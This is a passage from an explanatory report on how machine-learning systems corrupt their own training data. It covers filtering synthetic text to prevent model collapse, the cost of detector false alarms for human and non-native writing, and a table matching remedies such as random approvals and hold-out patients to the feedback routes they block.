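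In the last test, 70% of the material was synthetic. Removing up to 60% of all the material made no difference, but at 75% the filter was deleting human documents, and the model lost facts that appeared only in those documents. Myakala and colleagues did not test text from models trained on other models' output, so their results don't show whether the score detects the later stages of collapse.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can remove a lot of human writing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 collections are synthetic, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Filtering out everything it flags would remove 125 collections, 45 of them human. The paper warns that a detector could flag writing by non-native speakers for its limited vocabulary. Such writing is already scarce in training data, so a filter meant to protect rare content could make it scarcer.

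### Matching the remedy to the route

| Remedy | Route it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random approvals, investigations or showings | Missing outcomes | Small groups, unless the organisation samples them more heavily |
| Differences between decision-makers | Missing outcomes | People whom everyone refuses |
| Hold-out patients | Outcomes changed by the prediction | Urgent care, where withholding a score is too dangerous |
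| Partly random predictions, with records | Outcomes changed by the prediction | Changes in who enters the data |
| Unassisted labels | Influence on annotators | Private chatbot use and errors that people make unaided |
| Archived human data | Loss of rare content in model-written data | New events and subjects |
| External checking | Copied errors | Claims nobody can check, and hidden traits |
| Detection of synthetic text | Model-written data of unknown origin | Fluent text that escapes, and human text that doesn't |

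Regularization and restarting training from the initial model can stop an error from growing, but they don't provide the evidence needed to correct it. Comparing the retrained model with a control that is never retrained measures the effect of retraining but doesn't remove it.

Some systems need more than one remedy. A lender that refuses its riskiest applicants and charges the next riskiest more would need to approve a random sample of the first group and offer the standard rate to a random sample of the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is currently an obstacle to setting interest rates at random.
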